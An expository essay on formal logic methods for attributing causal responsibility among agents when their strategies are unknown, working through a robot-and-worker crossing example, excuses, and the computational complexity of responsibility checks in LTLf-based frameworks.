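# Attributing responsibility when other agents' strategies are unknown

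## Why responsibility seems to require knowing everyone's strategy

Responsibility attribution means working out, after an event, which agents are responsible for it. Courts and accident investigators do this routinely, and researchers in philosophy, logic and computer science have tried to state exact rules for it, partly so that artificial agents can apply them to themselves and one another. Most of the formal work concerns causal responsibility, which means that an agent's choice brought an outcome about or let it happen. An agent can be causally responsible for a harm without being to blame for it, because it may have had good reasons for what it did.

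Under a common counterfactual test, an agent is causally responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented the outcome while everyone else's strategy stayed the same. A strategy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation that could arise, so applying the test requires knowing what the other agents would have done in situations that never arose. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) observes that the test demands more knowledge of other agents than anyone is likely to have, and leaves the problem to future work.

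### A robot and a worker

A robot approaches a crossing where a worker is standing. The robot either sounds its horn or stays silent. The worker, who can tell whether the horn sounded, then either waits or steps out. They collide if and only if the worker steps out.

An *action* is one thing an agent does at one moment, such as sounding the horn. The *record* is the sequence of actions and states that someone observed, which the formal papers call a history. Here the record is silence, step, collision. A *strategy* specifies an action for every situation the agent might have faced, including those not in the record. The robot moves first and has nothing to react to, so its strategy is one action, horn or silence. The worker might face either the horn or silence and has two possible actions in each case, which makes four strategies. We can name each strategy with a pair of words, giving the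 response to the horn first and the response to silence second.

| Worker's strategy (after horn / after silence) | If the robot sounds its horn | If the robot stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| wait/wait | no collision | collision avoided |
| wait/step | no collision | collision |
| step/wait | collision | no collision |
| step/step | collision | collision |

The third row describes a worker who would stand still without the horn but would be startled into the robot's path if it sounded.

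A *strategy profile* is a list with one strategy for each agent. Given the starting state and the rules for how actions change the world, a profile produces exactly one record. But different profiles can produce the same record, which causes most of the difficulty in attributing responsibility.

Having a strategy, as defined here, does not require forethought. A worker who has never thought about horns still has a strategy if there is a fact about what he would do on hearing one. There may not always be such a fact. The worker might wait on some occasions and step out on others, even in indistinguishable circumstances. A policy, which gives probabilities of actions instead of fixed actions, would then describe him better. The basic definitions do not cover this possibility.

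### Passive and active responsibility

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) uses two notions of responsibility, which it traces to a 2014 paper by Lorini, Longin and Mayor. (LTLf is a logical language for describing finite sequences of events.) An agent is passively responsible for an outcome when it let the outcome happen, and actively responsible when it made the outcome happen.

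In symbols, let $i$ be the agent under judgement, $\sigma_i$ its strategy, and $\sigma_{-i}$ the strategies of all the others. Write $Play(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})$ for the record that these strategies produce together, and write $\models \varphi$ after a record in which the outcome $\varphi$ occurs. Agent $i$ is *passively responsible* for $\varphi$ if

$$Play(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}) \models \varphi \quad\text{and there is some } \sigma'_i \text{ such that}\quad Play(\sigma'_i,\sigma_{-i}) \not\models \varphi.$$

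Passive responsibility requires that the outcome occurred and that some other strategy of $i$'s would have prevented it against the same $\sigma_{-i}$. In their 2024 paper, Parker and colleagues compare this to a trial in which an accuser must name an alternative $\sigma'_i$ and claim that the outcome would not have occurred if the agent had followed it. The agent is passively responsible if at least one such accusation is true.

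*Active responsibility* needs one more ingredient, the set $\Sigma$ of admissible strategies, meaning the strategies of the others that the model allows at all. Agent $i$ is actively responsible for $\varphi$ if

$$Play(\sigma_i,\tau) \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } \tau \in \Sigma, \quad\text{and}\quad Play(\sigma'_i,\tau') \not\models \varphi \ \text{ for some } \sigma'_i \text{ and some } \tau' \in \Sigma.$$

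An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its strategy forced the outcome whatever the others did, and the outcome was avoidable. Without the second condition, an agent would be actively responsible for unavoidable outcomes such as the sunrise.

If all four of the worker's strategies are admissible, the robot is not actively responsible for the collision, because a worker following wait/wait would have stayed put after the silence. We can conclude this without knowing the worker's actual strategy, since the definition ranges over all admissible strategies. Passive responsibility, however, depends on the actual strategy $\sigma_{-i}$, which appears in the formula. Whether the accusation "you should have sounded the horn" is true depends on what the worker would have done next.

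The worker is easier to judge on the passive test. The record shows that the robot's strategy was to stay silent, and the worker could have avoided the collision by waiting. He is therefore passively responsible, whatever he would have done after a horn. His active responsibility again depends on a strategy that the record doesn't fully show, this time his own. He forced the collision if he was following step/step, but not if he was following wait/step, because then a horn would have stopped him.

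These tests can also fail when nothing about the agents is unknown. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) describes three men who push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. Any one of them could have stopped without changing the result, so none is passively responsible, and none could have forced the result alone, so none is actively responsible either. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which no individual is responsible under either test. To cover such cases, the paper adds a notion under which a man is responsible if he belongs to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the other members' actions would not have guaranteed it without his.

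### When the record is enough

The 2023 model avoids the problem of unknown strategies because each agent follows a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions it carries out no matter what the others do. The agent's record therefore contains all the information needed for the test.

In that paper's example, two vehicles are at a junction, and each can move or wait at each of two steps. Both move at once and collide. The first vehicle is passively responsible because it could have avoided the collision by waiting one step and then moving, while the second, following its plan of "move, move", went through ahead of it. This holds even if the second driver would have reacted to seeing the first vehicle wait, because the vehicles choose their first actions simultaneously and the second would already have been across before its driver could react.

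De Giacomo and colleagues give another example, in which a robot tends a plant that should be watered exactly once during the day. The robot waters it in the morning and rain falls in the evening, so the plant is watered twice. If it would have rained that evening regardless, the plant would have been watered exactly once had the robot done nothing, so the robot is passively responsible for the failure. Real weather does not depend on whether the robot waters the plant, so a rain gauge gives the investigator as much information as any theory of the weather's "strategy" could.

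The same goes for the worker at the crossing if he is wearing ear defenders and cannot see the robot. He cannot tell the horn from silence, so he has only two strategies, to wait or to step. The record of his step therefore contains his whole strategy, and the robot could not have prevented the collision by sounding its horn. The original case is hard because the worker would have reacted to the horn. The record is insufficient when another agent could have noticed a different choice by the judged agent and could still have affected the outcome.

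### What Parker, Grandi and Lorini left open

When agents deal with one another over time, what each one does usually depends on what has happened so far. The 2024 model allows for this by defining a strategy as a function $\sigma: Hist \to Act$, which assigns an action to every possible history. The running example is a cleaning robot called Anna in a shopping centre, where a customer, Ben, may help her or get in her way, for instance by standing in front of a bin she has come to empty. Whether Anna could have emptied the bin depends on how Ben would have responded if she had tried a different approach.

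Parker and colleagues concede that attributing responsibility in this way requires full knowledge of all agents' strategies, which they call "a very strong demand", particularly if some of the agents are humans. Agents have nothing in the model to help them guess these strategies, because they have no information about the others' goals, values or rationality and cannot communicate.

They could set the difficulty aside because they dealt mainly with *anticipation*, the question of which responsibility an agent might incur by choosing a given strategy. An agent can answer this question before acting, without knowing what the others will do. It simulates every case of what their strategies might be and checks whether it would be responsible in any of them. The other agents' strategies are known in each simulation because the agent sets them.

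The robot at the crossing can do this calculation in full. If it stays silent, it will be passively responsible should the worker turn out to be of the wait/step kind. If it sounds the horn, it will be passively responsible should he turn out to be step/wait. Both choices therefore carry some anticipated passive responsibility, and the robot can know so in advance with only the list of four strategies in hand. (Whether it would have an excuse is a further matter.)

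After the collision, the investigator wants to know whether the robot could have prevented it, given how this particular worker responds to horns. This method can no longer settle that, because it shows only that the robot would be responsible under some strategy, which was already true before the robot set off.

### Two kinds of ignorance

An investigator may not know what an agent did, for example because the camera at the crossing was broken and nobody knows whether the robot sounded its horn. The investigator may also not know what an agent would have done if things had gone differently. Accident reports tend to describe both as "incomplete evidence", but they need different remedies.

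With cameras on every wall, microphones, and a log of every signal in the robot's circuits, an investigator would know for certain that the robot was silent, that the worker stepped out and that they collided. The recordings still could not show how the worker would have responded to the horn, because it never sounded. De Giacomo and colleagues make the general point that an observer can read the other agents' actions off a fully observed record, but can infer only a *set* of strategies consistent with it.

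A strategy *fits* the record if it would have produced the agent's part of it. The record contains silence followed by a step, which rules out wait/wait and step/wait. Two strategies remain:

| Fitting strategy | What happened after silence | What would have happened after the horn | Is the robot passively responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait/step | collision | no collision | yes |
| step/step | collision | collision | no |

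The two rows agree on everything that anyone saw, and they give opposite verdicts.

De Giacomo and colleagues therefore distinguish attribution against a known strategy from attribution based on a record. They remark that the first is convenient but uncommon in practice. Later work has still kept the known-strategy form. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) defines passive responsibility relative to a stated strategy for every agent and requires only that these strategies fit the record. One of its examples shows how much the attribution can depend on which strategies are stated.

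In an example from Karimian and colleagues, two killers each put half of a lethal dose into a drink. A waiter serves it to the victim, while a guard who could have intervened does nothing. On their analysis, the guard is passively responsible for the attempted murder and the waiter is not, even though serving the drink was one of its causes. The waiter could not have prevented the attempt by refusing, because the second killer's strategy is to serve the drink himself if nobody has done so by the third step. He never does, because the waiter serves it first. If his strategy had been never to serve the drink, the record of events would be identical, but the waiter would be passively responsible because nobody else would have served it. Karimian and colleagues can clear her because they wrote the killer's strategy themselves, but a detective with only the footage from the bar could not, because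 it would be the same in both cases.

### How the strategies multiply

The robot and the worker leave the investigator with just two fitting strategies. Larger cases get out of hand fast. If an agent has two actions in each of $n$ situations, it can combine them in

$$\underbrace{2 \times 2 \times \dots \times 2}_{n} = 2^n$$

ways, so it has $2^n$ strategies. A record in which the agent acted in $m$ of those situations settles $m$ entries of its strategy and leaves the others free, so $2^{n-m}$ strategies fit. For the worker $n=2$ and $m=1$, which gives the two strategies above.

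The number of situations itself grows quickly as encounters get longer. Suppose the robot signals several times, each time with the horn or silence, and the worker chooses between two actions after each signal, taking account of all the signals so far. He could be in any of two situations after the first signal, four after the second, and eight after the third. With $T$ signals the total is $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^T = 2^{T+1} - 2$, but a record of one encounter covers only $T$ of them.

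| Signals | Situations | Possible strategies | Strategies that fit a complete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 67,108,864 |

With four signals, the record rules out 15 of every 16 strategies, which leaves more than 67 million. A second worker with the same choices would square that number.

The investigator needs somewhat less information than these figures suggest, because most of the missing entries are irrelevant to any given accusation. To test the claim that the robot should have sounded its horn all four times, the investigator needs only the worker's responses along that path, which is at most four entries. To prove the robot passively responsible, the investigator needs only one alternative that would have prevented the collision. Clearing the robot is harder, because the investigator would have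 to know that all fifteen other sequences of signals would also have ended in a collision. Yet even in the smallest version of the problem, the single missing entry is enough to leave the verdict open.

### People and programs

Parker and colleagues have good reason to single out humans in their 2024 remark. If a driverless forklift were in the worker's place, an engineer could examine its strategy. After the collision, she could restore the software to its state just before the robot arrived, feed it the sound of a horn, and watch what it did. If the code contained a line that halted the vehicle whenever it detected a horn, she might not even need to run it.

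*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) represents the strategy of the agent under judgement as a finite machine consisting of a list of states, an action for each state, and a rule for moving between states on each input. The running time of the paper's procedures grows only polynomially with the size of this machine. The other side is represented by a specification of its admissible strategies, and the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of that specification. The paper considers only an agent assessing its own conduct, not an outside judge, who may not have access to any agent's machine.

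No one can return the worker to the state he was in just before the robot hit him. An investigator can ask him whether he would have waited if the robot had sounded a horn, but he may not know, and he has an interest in saying yes, because that would make the robot passively responsible along with him. She can also re-enact the encounter with the horn, but the worker has now been hit by a robot and will probably respond to the horn more cautiously than he would have before.

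The contrast between people and programs is real but easy to overstate. If a program chooses partly at random, a rerun can differ from the original unless someone saved the random numbers. If it depends on sensors and timing, the engineer has to reproduce how a horn would have sounded in that building at that moment, which takes some guesswork. The software may have learned or received an update since the accident, and its owner may refuse to hand over the old version. When a program's behaviour comes from a large trained network, even the complete code does not give anyone a readable rule. The engineer can try one situation after another, but the table above suggests that she will not get far towards the whole strategy.

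Some people are more predictable than some software. If a railway signaller has followed a rulebook for twenty years, an investigator has decent grounds for saying what he would have done, perhaps better grounds than for a program that its maker retrains every week. But the investigator is still inferring the signaller's strategy rather than reading it directly. A program's behaviour can also depend on a human's strategy. If the forklift stops at a horn only when a remote operator confirms the order, rerunning the software won't show the engineer what the operator would have done, because each run will wait for a person to press a button.

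## Judging from the record alone

An investigator who does not know the other agents' strategies can start with the record alone. She treats each agent's recorded moves as a plan that the agent would have carried out whatever the others did, and asks what would have happened if only the agent under judgement had acted differently. Parker and colleagues defined responsibility this way in 2023, writing about planning software, but an investigator can also apply their definitions to people and machines that react to one another.

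### Holding the recorded moves fixed

The 2023 definitions apply the passive and active tests to plans instead of strategies. They also add what the paper calls *contributive responsibility*, the group notion that covers the three men and the car. An agent bears this responsibility if it belongs to a group that guaranteed the outcome and could not have done so without that agent.

At the crossing, the robot's plan was to stay silent and the worker's was to step out. If the robot had sounded its horn instead, the worker would still have stepped out and they would still have collided, so the robot is not passively responsible. It is not actively responsible either, because there would have been no collision if the worker had waited. Nor is it contributively responsible, because the robot alone did not guarantee the collision, and although the robot and the worker together did, the worker's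 step was enough to guarantee it without the robot.

The worker is responsible in all of them. He could have waited, his step led to a collision whatever the robot did, and a group consisting of him alone passes the test for contributive responsibility. When strategies were considered, his active responsibility depended on whether he would also have stepped out after a horn. The fixed-plan method assumes that he would have, since holding his step fixed is equivalent to giving him the strategy step/step.

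Parker and colleagues prove that, under their contributive notion, somebody is always responsible for an avoidable outcome. The proof begins with the group of all agents, whose actions together determine everything that happens and so guarantee the outcome. If we remove agents one at a time until nobody is left, the guarantee must disappear at some point, because the empty group cannot guarantee an avoidable outcome. The agent whose removal ends the guarantee is contributively responsible. At the crossing, that agent is the worker. The theorem is reassuring about responsibility gaps, but it doesn't help an investigator who suspects that the robot should share the responsibility.

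The fixed-plan verdict is right if the worker was wearing ear defenders and could not have reacted to the horn, but wrong if the worker would have waited on hearing it. Engineers fit horns to robots because people usually wait when they hear one.

The method can also wrongly classify an agent as responsible. In the poisoning case from Karimian and colleagues, it treats the second killer as someone who would never have served the drink. It therefore classifies the waiter as passively responsible, although the killer was ready to take her place.

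The 2023 model represents an unavailable action as one that changes nothing, so every plan can run to its end in every situation, and the investigator gets no warning when a replay stops making sense. In the junction example, when the first vehicle waits in the replay, the second vehicle crosses at the first step and then repeats the crossing action, with no effect. This is harmless in the example, but if a person were driving the second vehicle, it would be odd to hold that repeated action fixed.

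The same paper adds a condition about knowledge. An agent bears *agentive* active responsibility only if its plan would have led to the outcome from every starting state it considered possible. If the worker thought the robot might be parked in another building, then as far as he knew, stepping out might have been harmless, so he does not bear agentive active responsibility. His uncertainty does not exempt him from passive responsibility, for which the knowledge condition is only that the agent considered the outcome possible. The actual outcome always meets this condition because every agent in the model fully knows how actions work. Parker and colleagues say it would be more intuitive to ask whether the outcome was reasonably likely from the agent's point of view, but their model does not include probabilities.

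### One fitting strategy is enough

If holding the moves fixed assumes too much about the worker, the investigator can look at every strategy he might have had. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* takes this approach. An agent is passively responsible on the basis of a record if at least one admissible strategy of the others fits the record and makes the agent passively responsible. In symbols, for a record $h$ in which the outcome $\varphi$ occurs, agent $i$ is responsible if

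$$\text{there are some } \tau \in \Sigma \text{ that fits } h \text{ and some } \sigma'_i \text{ such that } Play(\sigma'_i,\tau)\not\models\varphi.$$

The horn would have prevented the collision against wait/step, one of the two strategies that fit the record at the crossing. One such strategy is enough, so the robot is now passively responsible.

To apply the definition by machine, a program needs a description of the fitting strategies that does not list them one by one. De Giacomo and colleagues give one as a formula. Write $Y_k$ for the agent's recorded move at step $k$ and $X_k$ for the others' recorded reply, and read $\bullet$ as "at the next step, if there is one". For a record with steps $0$ to $n$, the formula is

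$$\mathcal{E}_h = (Y_0 \to X_0)\ \wedge\ \big((Y_0\wedge \bullet Y_1)\to \bullet X_1\big)\ \wedge\ \dots\ \wedge\ \big((Y_0\wedge\dots\wedge\bullet^n Y_n)\to\bullet^n X_n\big).$$

The formula requires the other agents to repeat their recorded replies as long as the agent repeats its recorded moves, but it doesn't constrain anyone once the agent departs from the record.

For the collision, the formula has a single clause, "if the robot is silent, the worker steps out". The strategies wait/wait and step/wait violate it, and the other two satisfy it. Now suppose the robot had two chances to signal and was silent both times, and the worker waited after the first silence and stepped out after the second. The formula then has two clauses, and the worker's 16 strategies that fit the record are the ones that satisfy both.

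The investigator combines this formula with $\mathcal{E}$, the specification of which strategies are admissible. If all the workers have been trained to stop reliably for a horn, she can write "if the horn sounds, the worker waits" into $\mathcal{E}$. Only wait/step then remains, and the robot's responsibility is no longer in doubt. If they all wear ear defenders, only step/step remains, and the robot could not have changed the outcome. The formula for the record comes from the cameras, but somebody has to write $\mathcal{E}$, and the papers take it as given.

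*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* proves that an agent is passively responsible on a record if and only if its strategy was not dominant against the fitting, admissible strategies. A strategy is *dominant* if, whatever strategy the others follow, it avoids the outcome whenever any of the agent's strategies would. Whether a strategy is dominant is a familiar question in strategy synthesis, the branch of computer science that constructs strategies automatically. Silence is not dominant, because it fails against wait/step and sounding the horn does not.

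The procedure for checking dominance searches for a second record in which the outcome does not occur, rather than trying each strategy in turn. In the second record, the other agents may act differently only after the agent has acted differently. "Horn, wait, no collision" is acceptable because the robot departs from the original record before the worker does. "Silence, wait, no collision" is not acceptable because the worker responds differently to the same signal, and no single strategy could produce both this record and the original.

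This formulation also shows how easily the definition is satisfied. If every strategy is admissible, an agent is passively responsible whenever it could have acted differently and the others might then have avoided the outcome. Suppose the robot could also have blinked a status light. The worker now has three situations to respond to and eight possible strategies. Four of these fit the record, and in two of those four he would have waited after a blink. One such strategy is enough to make the robot passively responsible for not blinking its light. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the only way to avoid it within the framework is to exclude workers who would wait after a blink from $\mathcal{E}$.

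### Requiring every fitting strategy

One could instead hold an agent responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome against *every* admissible strategy that fits the record. The papers do not propose this test, but it is a useful comparison. Under it, the robot is not responsible, because a worker following step/step would have walked into its path whatever the robot did.

How the tests compare depends on which strategies of the worker are admissible:

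| Admissible strategies | Fitting strategies | Holding his step fixed | At least one fitting strategy | Every fitting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | wait/step, step/step | not responsible | responsible | not responsible |
| Only those that wait after a horn | wait/step | not responsible | responsible | responsible |
| Only those that ignore the horn | step/step | not responsible | not responsible | not responsible |

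The worker's actual strategy must be among the fitting ones, provided that $\mathcal{E}$ does not exclude it by mistake. So if the robot is responsible under the every-strategy test, it is responsible under the actual strategy, and if it is responsible under the actual strategy, it is responsible under the at-least-one test. When the two tests agree, as in the second and third rows, the investigator has her answer without knowing what the worker would have done. If they disagree, she cannot determine the answer from the record and the specification alone.

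The second row also shows the problem with holding the worker's step fixed. The investigator knows that the worker would have stopped for a horn, but the fixed-plan method ignores this.

With a permissive specification, the every-strategy test errs as far toward excusing the robot as the at-least-one test errs toward blaming it. If $\mathcal{E}$ admits workers who step out whether or not they are warned, no robot is responsible for hitting a worker merely because it failed to warn him, so a manufacturer could leave out the horn and still pass the test.

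The every-strategy test allows the preventing alternative to vary, so the horn might have worked against one fitting strategy and braking against another. This doesn't affect the result in games like these, where the players take turns and see each other's moves. As *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* notes, such games are *determined*, meaning that one side always has a winning strategy. If no single alternative would have avoided the outcome against all the fitting strategies, then some fitting strategy would have defeated every alternative, and the agent is not responsible. The every-strategy test is therefore equivalent to checking whether the agent could have guaranteed avoiding the outcome against every fitting strategy.

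### Excuses

Under the at-least-one test, the robot is responsible for staying silent, but it would also have been responsible if it had sounded the horn and hit a startled worker. This seems harsh, because the robot could not tell which kind of worker it was facing. Parker and colleagues (2024) let the agent answer an accusation with an excuse.

The accuser names an alternative that would have led to a better result. A *weak excuse* is a strategy the others might have had, against which the agent's actual choice would have done strictly better than that alternative. If the accuser says "you should have sounded your horn", the robot can reply that the horn might have startled the worker into its path, which is the strategy step/wait. The robot only has to claim that the worker might have had this strategy.

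A *strong excuse* must also match the size of the accusation. The agent has to name a case in which its choice would have beaten the alternative by at least as wide a margin as the alternative would have beaten its choice in fact. At the crossing this adds nothing, because the only thing at stake is one collision. It matters when an agent has several goals, as the cleaning robot Anna does. Suppose she has three jobs and three routes round the shopping centre, and the customer Ben has three possible strategies. The number of jobs she completes is as follows:

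| | Ben's strategy 1 | Ben's strategy 2 | Ben's strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Route B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Route C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose Anna takes route B, Ben turns out to be following strategy 1, and she completes no jobs. Route A would have given her three. She cannot offer a strong excuse, because route B never beats route A by more than two jobs, so it seems she should have preferred A to B. By the same reasoning, she should have preferred B to C if she takes route C against strategy 2, and C to A if she takes route A against strategy 3. These three judgements form a circle, so whichever route Anna picks, somebody can show that another was better.

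For this reason, Parker and colleagues drop strong excuses and keep weak ones. In the table, Anna always has a weak excuse, since each route beats each of the others against at least one of Ben's strategies. Weak excuses cannot produce a circle, because an agent lacks one exactly when the alternative does at least as well as its actual choice against everything the others might do. If A does at least as well as B in every case, and B does at least as well as C, then A does at least as well as C in every case.

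However, a weak excuse can rest on a very minor benefit. Suppose nobody on the site is ever startled by a horn, and the robot has a second, much less important goal of limiting noise. It stays silent and hits a worker who would have stopped for the horn. If he had been a wait/wait worker, silence would have avoided the collision just as well as the horn and kept the site quieter. The robot therefore has a weak excuse for the collision, based only on the noise it would have saved with a different worker. A strong excuse would have to involve something as important as the collision, so the robot has no strong excuse. The idea that an excuse should match the size of the accusation was sensible, and Parker and colleagues do not replace it with anything.

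An agent with no excuse bears *inexcusable passive responsibility*. For a single outcome, this means some alternative would have prevented it and dominated what the agent did. At the crossing, only the horn avoids a collision with a wait/step worker, and only silence avoids one with a step/wait worker. Neither choice dominates the other, so the robot has an excuse, although it is passively responsible under the at-least-one test.

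If training has stopped the workers from being startled by the horn, step/wait is no longer admissible. Sounding the horn then avoids the collision in every case where silence does, and in one more, so the robot's silence becomes inexcusable.

An agent can always avoid this kind of responsibility by planning ahead. A strategy is *best-effort* if no alternative strictly dominates it, that is, avoids the outcome in all the same cases and at least one more. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* notes that a best-effort strategy always exists, while a dominant one rarely does. The robot at the crossing has no dominant strategy, so it risks passive responsibility whatever it does. But silence and sounding the horn are both best-effort, so it should always have an excuse whichever it chooses.

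### Excuses and hindsight

The robot's excuse depends on a worker who would have waited after silence, but this worker did not wait, so the record rules out step/wait. If only strategies that fit the record count, wait/step and step/step remain. Silence fails against both, and the horn succeeds against wait/step, so the horn dominates silence and the robot no longer has an excuse.

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* gives two conflicting answers on whether step/wait should count. Its definition of inexcusable responsibility on a record (which it calls "strong") requires a fitting strategy against which the alternative would have worked, but tests dominance over *all* admissible strategies, so the robot has an excuse. Under the theorem meant to make this definition computable, however, an agent is inexcusably responsible if and only if its strategy was not best-effort against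 the *fitting* strategies, so the robot has no excuse.

The conflict extends beyond the crossing. Every fitting strategy, combined with what the agent did, produces the record, and the outcome occurs in the record. The agent's own strategy therefore never avoids the outcome against the fitting strategies. Any alternative dominates it, because the agent's strategy never does better. If even one alternative would have worked against one fitting strategy, the agent's strategy was not best-effort. This is also the condition for passive responsibility under the at-least-one test. On the theorem's account, then, inexcusable responsibility is the same as passive responsibility, and nobody who is responsible under that test has an excuse.

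The slip seems to come from the proof. In the 2024 version, De Giacomo and colleagues first prove the corresponding theorem for anticipation, where the definition and the theorem both compare strategies over the whole admissible set. They then say that the theorem for records can be proved the same way, with the admissible strategies replaced by those that fit the record. This works for passive responsibility, whose definition doesn't compare strategies in this way. For inexcusable responsibility, however, the replacement limits the dominance comparison to strategies that fit the record, while the definition makes that comparison over all admissible strategies.

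Their example of the robot gardener shows the problem. The robot waters the plant only in the morning, and they say that nobody can attribute inexcusable responsibility to it if the plant does not get watered exactly once, because its strategy was best-effort. But suppose it then rains in the evening, so the plant is watered twice. This record is consistent with rain that falls only in the evening, whatever the robot does. With such rain, the plant would have been watered exactly once if the robot had done nothing. By the theorem, the robot's strategy was not best-effort against the strategies that fit the record, so the robot is inexcusably responsible.

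The definition is the better of the two. De Giacomo and colleagues explain that an "inexcusable" agent cannot plead ignorance of what the others would do, because it had an option that was at least as good whatever they did. Whether it had such an option depends on what it could rule out when it acted. The robot could not rule out a startled worker before the worker had moved, and it should not lose its excuse because the investigator can rule him out afterwards. The investigator should therefore use the strategies that fit the record to decide whether the robot could have prevented the collision, and all the admissible strategies to decide whether it has an excuse.

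### What the checks cost

Parker and colleagues describe how to use an ordinary planning program to decide whether an agent is passively responsible under the 2023 definitions. The first run checks that the outcome occurred. The second holds everyone else's actions fixed and searches for a plan that would let the agent avoid the outcome. If the program finds one, the agent is passively responsible.

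They show that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a program can check any proposed plan quickly, but no known method finds a working plan quickly in every case. A robot that chooses thirty times whether to sound its horn has over a billion possible plans. Contributive responsibility looks harder because the program also has to search through groups of agents. With ten agents, each agent belongs to 512 groups.

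Strategies make the problem harder still. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* measures the cost separately for each part of the input, and states these results:

| Kind of responsibility | Cost as the description of the outcome grows | Cost as the specification of admissible strategies grows |
|---|---|---|
| Active | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Passive, anticipated or from a record | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
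| Inexcusable passive, anticipated or from a record | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the input, although all known methods for the hardest such problems can take exponential time. A problem in 2EXPTIME can take doubly exponential time, which in its simplest form is $2^{2^n}$ steps for an input of length $n$. That is about four billion steps for $n=5$ and eighteen billion billion for $n=6$. These are worst cases, and a short specification such as "workers wait after a horn" causes no difficulty.

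The computation needed grows only polynomially with the length of the record. An investigator can add hours of footage without much trouble, but each rule she adds about how workers behave may require much more computation. The procedures have to turn $\mathcal{E}$ into a machine that tracks whether the others are still obeying it, then work out the states from which they can keep obeying it whatever the agent does. The size of this machine can be doubly exponential in the length of $\mathcal{E}$.

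Checking for inexcusable responsibility takes more computation because the program has to evaluate the agent's play from each position it could have reached. A position is *winning* if the agent can guarantee that it will avoid the outcome, *losing* if it cannot avoid the outcome, and *pending* if it might avoid the outcome but cannot guarantee it. A best-effort strategy never leaves the agent worse off than its position allowed. The robot's position is pending at the start of the crossing and remains pending whether the robot stays silent or sounds the horn, so both choices are best-effort.

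The conflict over excuses affects part of the last row. If the theorem were right, the passive and inexcusable tests on a record would be the same test. One test cannot be both PSPACE-complete and 2EXPTIME-complete in the description of the outcome, because some problems in 2EXPTIME are provably outside PSPACE. If the definition is right, the stated complexity of attributing inexcusable responsibility from a record may still be correct, but the proof relies on the theorem and so doesn't establish it. The results for anticipation do not depend on the theorem.

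There is no comparable result for the case where the investigator knows the others' strategies. De Giacomo and colleagues leave it to future work because it would require a way to restrict and represent sets of those strategies. If finite machines can represent the strategies, known techniques can decide the question, but they do not give exact bounds on the computation required.

### When the investigator judges a person

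These papers assume that the strategy of the agent being judged is known, which suits a robot assessing itself. If the worker is being judged instead, the robot's program is the other agent's strategy, and the worker's strategy is unknown.

The investigator can judge passive responsibility without knowing the worker's strategy, because that strategy, whatever it was, produced the record. She needs only the record and some knowledge of the robot's strategy, which she may be able to get from its code.

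Inexcusable responsibility is different, because the investigator has to compare the alternative with the worker's whole strategy, including what he would have done in situations that never arose. At the original crossing, she can judge him without knowing his whole strategy. He could have kept his response to the horn and changed only his response to silence. This alternative does just as well as his actual strategy if the horn sounds and better if it doesn't, so he is inexcusably responsible whatever his response to the horn was.

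She is less fortunate if the worker moves first. Suppose he either stays back or steps into the robot's path. If he steps in, the robot either drives on and hits him or brakes. If it brakes, he either keeps walking, which is safe, or freezes, in which case the robot starts up again and hits him. If he stays back, the robot either passes him safely or cuts the corner and clips him. Its four strategies pair a response to his stepping in with a response to his staying back:

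| Worker's strategy | drive/pass | drive/clip | brake/pass | brake/clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay back | safe | collision | safe | collision |
| Step in, keep walking if it brakes | collision | collision | safe | safe |
| Step in, freeze if it brakes | collision | collision | collision | collision |

The record shows that the worker stepped in, the robot drove on, and they collided. Two of the robot's strategies, drive/pass and drive/clip, fit this record. Staying back would have prevented the collision if the robot's strategy was drive/pass, so the worker is passively responsible under the at-least-one test, whether or not he would have frozen. If the investigator reads the robot's code and finds that it would have passed him safely had he stayed back, he is also passively responsible under the every-strategy test.

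He has an excuse if he would have kept walking had the robot braked, because stepping in was then the better choice against brake/clip. He has no excuse if he would have frozen, because stepping in was then never better than staying back. The robot did not brake, so the record does not show which he would have done, and the robot's code cannot show it either.

The papers give no rule for judging an agent whose own strategy is unknown. The investigator could extend the at-least-one test to the worker's own strategies, in which case he would have no excuse, because he might have frozen. Or she could deny the worker an excuse only if he lacks one under every strategy that fits his conduct, in which case he would be excused, because he might have kept walking.

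## Asking what the agent could have guaranteed

Another approach holds an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the record, it could have guaranteed that the outcome would not occur. An agent can *guarantee* something if it has a strategy that secures it whatever the others do, so the investigator does not have to work out what the others would actually have done.

In symbols, write $h_k$ for the first $k$ steps of the record $h$. Agent $i$ is responsible for an outcome $\varphi$ that occurs in $h$ if, for some $k$, there is some $\sigma'_i$ that fits $h_k$ such that

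$$Play(\sigma'_i,\tau)\not\models\varphi \quad\text{for every } \tau\in\Sigma \text{ that fits } h_k.$$

The robot at the crossing could not guarantee that the worker would stay out of its path. A worker with the step/wait strategy would have stepped out after a horn, and one with the wait/step strategy would have stepped out after silence, so neither sounding the horn nor staying silent was safe against all four strategies. The worker moved last and could have guaranteed safety by waiting. He alone is responsible, and the investigator can establish this from the record and the rules of the crossing.

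The every-strategy test also cleared the robot. The two tests always agree when agents take turns, see one another's moves and may follow any strategy. An alternative that would have prevented the outcome must depart from the record at some point, and the record does not constrain what the others do after that. If the alternative works against every strategy that fits the record, it works against anything the others could have done from that point on, so it would have guaranteed that the outcome was prevented.

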